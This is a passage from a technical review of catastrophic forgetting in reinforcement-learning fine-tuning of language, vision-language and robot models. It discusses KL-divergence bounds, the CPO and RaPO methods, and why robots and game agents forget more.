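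Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and answers have 200 tokens. If D is 0.0001, accuracy can change by at most 10 percentage points. If D is 0.01, the limit is 100 points, which rules nothing out. A larger D doesn't mean the model has forgotten, because it could word every answer differently and still be correct.

The bound depends on the old task's prompts, while the usual penalty measures KL divergence on the new task's prompts. The network with two shared weights shows why these can differ. Task A has the input (1, 0) and task B has (1, 1). If the first weight rises by 1 and the second falls by 1, B's output stays the same while A's rises by 1. A penalty measured only on B would be zero despite the damage to A. If B's input were (0, 1), the penalty would limit changes to the second weight, even though they don't affect A.

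Luo and colleagues conclude that the usual penalty slows learning without reducing forgetting, but their own figures are more favourable to it. In the 4-billion-parameter model, the penalty reduced forgetting from 10.9 to 6.5 points and raised final accuracy. In a 2-billion-parameter model, it reduced forgetting from 11.6 to 6.5 points, but the model learned much less to begin with and its final accuracy was two points lower. So a penalty on the new task's prompts can protect old skills, though how much it slows new learning varies.

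The bound may still fit Shenfeld and colleagues' finding that divergence on the new task predicts forgetting. If the old and new prompts are similar enough, a model that changes little on the new ones will usually change little on the old ones. Luo and colleagues accept that this can happen, and their tasks may have been too different for this prediction to work well.

### Continual Policy Optimization

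Measuring D directly would require old data, so Luo and colleagues approximate it. For a small change d in the weights, D is roughly ½ dᵀFd, the quantity behind EWC's penalty, but estimating the Fisher matrix F takes extra gradient calculations. Continual Policy Optimization (CPO) instead uses the distance each weight moved while the model learned the old task, on the idea that weights with a strong influence on the old task's answers tend to receive larger updates.

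After each task, CPO adds the weights that changed most to a protected set. While the model learns the next task, CPO penalizes changes to these weights in proportion to the absolute size of each change. This penalty pulls a weight toward its old value with constant force, so most protected weights stay almost unchanged. An L2 penalty pulls less strongly as a weight nears its old value, which permits many small changes.

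The choice of weights and the choice of penalty both mattered. Protecting a random set of weights of the same size gave a final accuracy of 56.2%, about the same as no protection (55.9%). Protecting the right weights with an L2 penalty gave 57.4%, and combining both choices gave 67.3%. Behaviour on old tasks' prompts also changed much less under CPO than under GSPO, as the bound suggests. Like the comparison between EWC and L2 in the robot arm, these results indicate that forgetting depends on which weights move.

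The theoretical link between a weight's movement and its importance is weaker than the experimental results, because it assumes plain gradient descent, while large models usually train with optimisers that rescale each weight's steps. CPO also worked less well in the smallest model. With 2 billion parameters, accuracy fell by 11.5 points under CPO and 14.8 under GSPO. With 8 billion, it fell by 1.8 points under CPO and 13.8 under GSPO.

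### New classes and new styles

*Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting in Visual Continual Learning with Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (Lou, Guo et al., 2026) compares two kinds of task sequence. In the first, Qwen2-VL-2B learned 200 image classes in ten tasks of 20 classes each, with five labelled images per class and no access to images from earlier tasks. At the end, it had to choose among all 200 classes. Accuracy on old tasks fell by an average of 39.8 points after supervised fine-tuning and 20.0 points after GRPO, a reinforcement learning method.

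In the second kind of sequence, the classes stayed the same and only the style of the images changed. On a set of six styles, supervised fine-tuning lost 1.3 points and GRPO lost 0.3. In object detection, GRPO also lost more with new classes (6.7 points) than with new styles (1.2). The two kinds of sequence used different datasets, so the comparison between them is approximate, but the difference is large for both training methods.

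Lou and colleagues also tested whether smaller changes in behaviour cause less forgetting. Equally correct answers differed widely in how far the model had moved from its previous version in producing them. Using two variants of GRPO, the researchers found that the model forgot less when they rewarded only the correct answers with below-average change, and more when they rewarded only those with above-average change. Because they changed the rewards but not the tasks, this is better evidence of cause than a correlation.

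Their full method, Retention-aware Policy Optimization (RaPO), adds a graded bonus to the reward:

bonus = 0.5 × exp(−20 × change)

where "change" is the average difference per token between the log-probabilities that the new and previous models give the answer. An answer with a change of 0.02 earns a bonus of 0.34, and one with 0.10 earns 0.07. With a second adjustment that steadies the size of updates between tasks, RaPO reduced forgetting from 20.0 to 4.7 points on the ten tasks.

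This bonus measures change on the new task's prompts, which Luo and colleagues consider the wrong place to measure it. It may work here because every task uses the same kind of question about an image, so old and new prompts are similar. The bonus also affects which correct answer the model learns from, whereas the usual penalty applies equally to answers with the same reward.

### Why do robots and games lose almost everything?

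Under plain sequential training, the Continual World arm and the parking agent that used PPO kept almost none of their earlier skills. No reinforcement-learning result above comes close to that. Four differences could explain the gap, but researchers have tested them unevenly:

| Possible reason | Tested in language and vision-language models? | Tested in robots or games? |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Indirectly, with older and newer tasks | Partly, with pretrained networks of two sizes |
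| Overlap between tasks | Indirectly, with new classes and new styles | Indirectly, with similar parking tasks |
| Size of the policy change | Yes, by changing rewards, labels and penalties | Yes, by penalising changes to the policy |
| No learned critic | No | Partly, by changing how the critic learns |

Pre-training probably explains some of the gap, since familiar tasks need smaller changes to the model. Lai and colleagues and Luo and colleagues both trained 8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3-VL with GRPO. The model lost an average of 0.2 points on three older tasks and 9.5 on five newer ones. With supervised fine-tuning, it lost 7.1 points on the older tasks and 20.0 on the newer ones. But the newer sequence was also longer, and the training settings differed.

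Pre-training alone isn't enough to prevent forgetting. In the experiments by Hu and colleagues, a pre-trained robot model kept its skills only if it was large and its original weights stayed frozen. Plain fine-tuning ruined the pre-trained NetHack policy. None of these studies trained the same network on the same sequence of tasks with and without pre-training.

Overlap between tasks clearly matters in the image experiments. It also mattered in Chen and colleagues' simulation, where reinforcement learning forgot more as the new target moved away. But overlap can't explain the whole gap either, because the parking tasks were very similar and PPO still forgot them.

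Pretrained robot models take a written instruction, as *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* describes, and language models take a prompt, so the input usually identifies the task. But that information alone did little to protect the Continual World arm from forgetting.

The size of the policy change is the best-supported explanation, because researchers have varied it deliberately in both cases. Language models forgot less when their training favoured small changes. In NetHack, performance collapsed without a penalty on departures from the old policy and reached a record score with one, though those runs also differed in another setting. An agent that learns from scratch has to change its policy a great deal, since it starts each sequence with no useful behaviour. It is still unclear whether a given amount of change causes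 as much forgetting in a robot arm as in a language model, because these studies did not measure change on a common scale.

This also shows why on-policy data does not always protect an agent from forgetting. In both parking and NetHack, PPO learns from its own recent actions, but its policy also decides which states it visits, whereas a language model's prompts come from a fixed list however badly it answers them. PPO limits each update, but many small updates can still add up to a large change in the policy.

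The shape of the policy's output distribution may also matter. The Continual World actor outputs a single bell curve for each number in an action, and in the simulation by Chen and colleagues, a model with a single curve forgot more under reinforcement learning than under supervised learning. The comparison is only suggestive, because a robot's policy can place its curve differently for each observation and the simulation had no observations.

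The absence of a critic is the least tested of the four reasons. GRPO uses only the rewards of the current answers, so it avoids bootstrapping and the spread of wrong value estimates. The critic caused much of the harm when the robot arm replayed old experience through its usual loss. But image classifiers can lose an old task completely without a critic, and the NetHack agents that kept their skills had critics. None of these studies tested the critic's effect directly by training the same language model on the same sequence with and without one.
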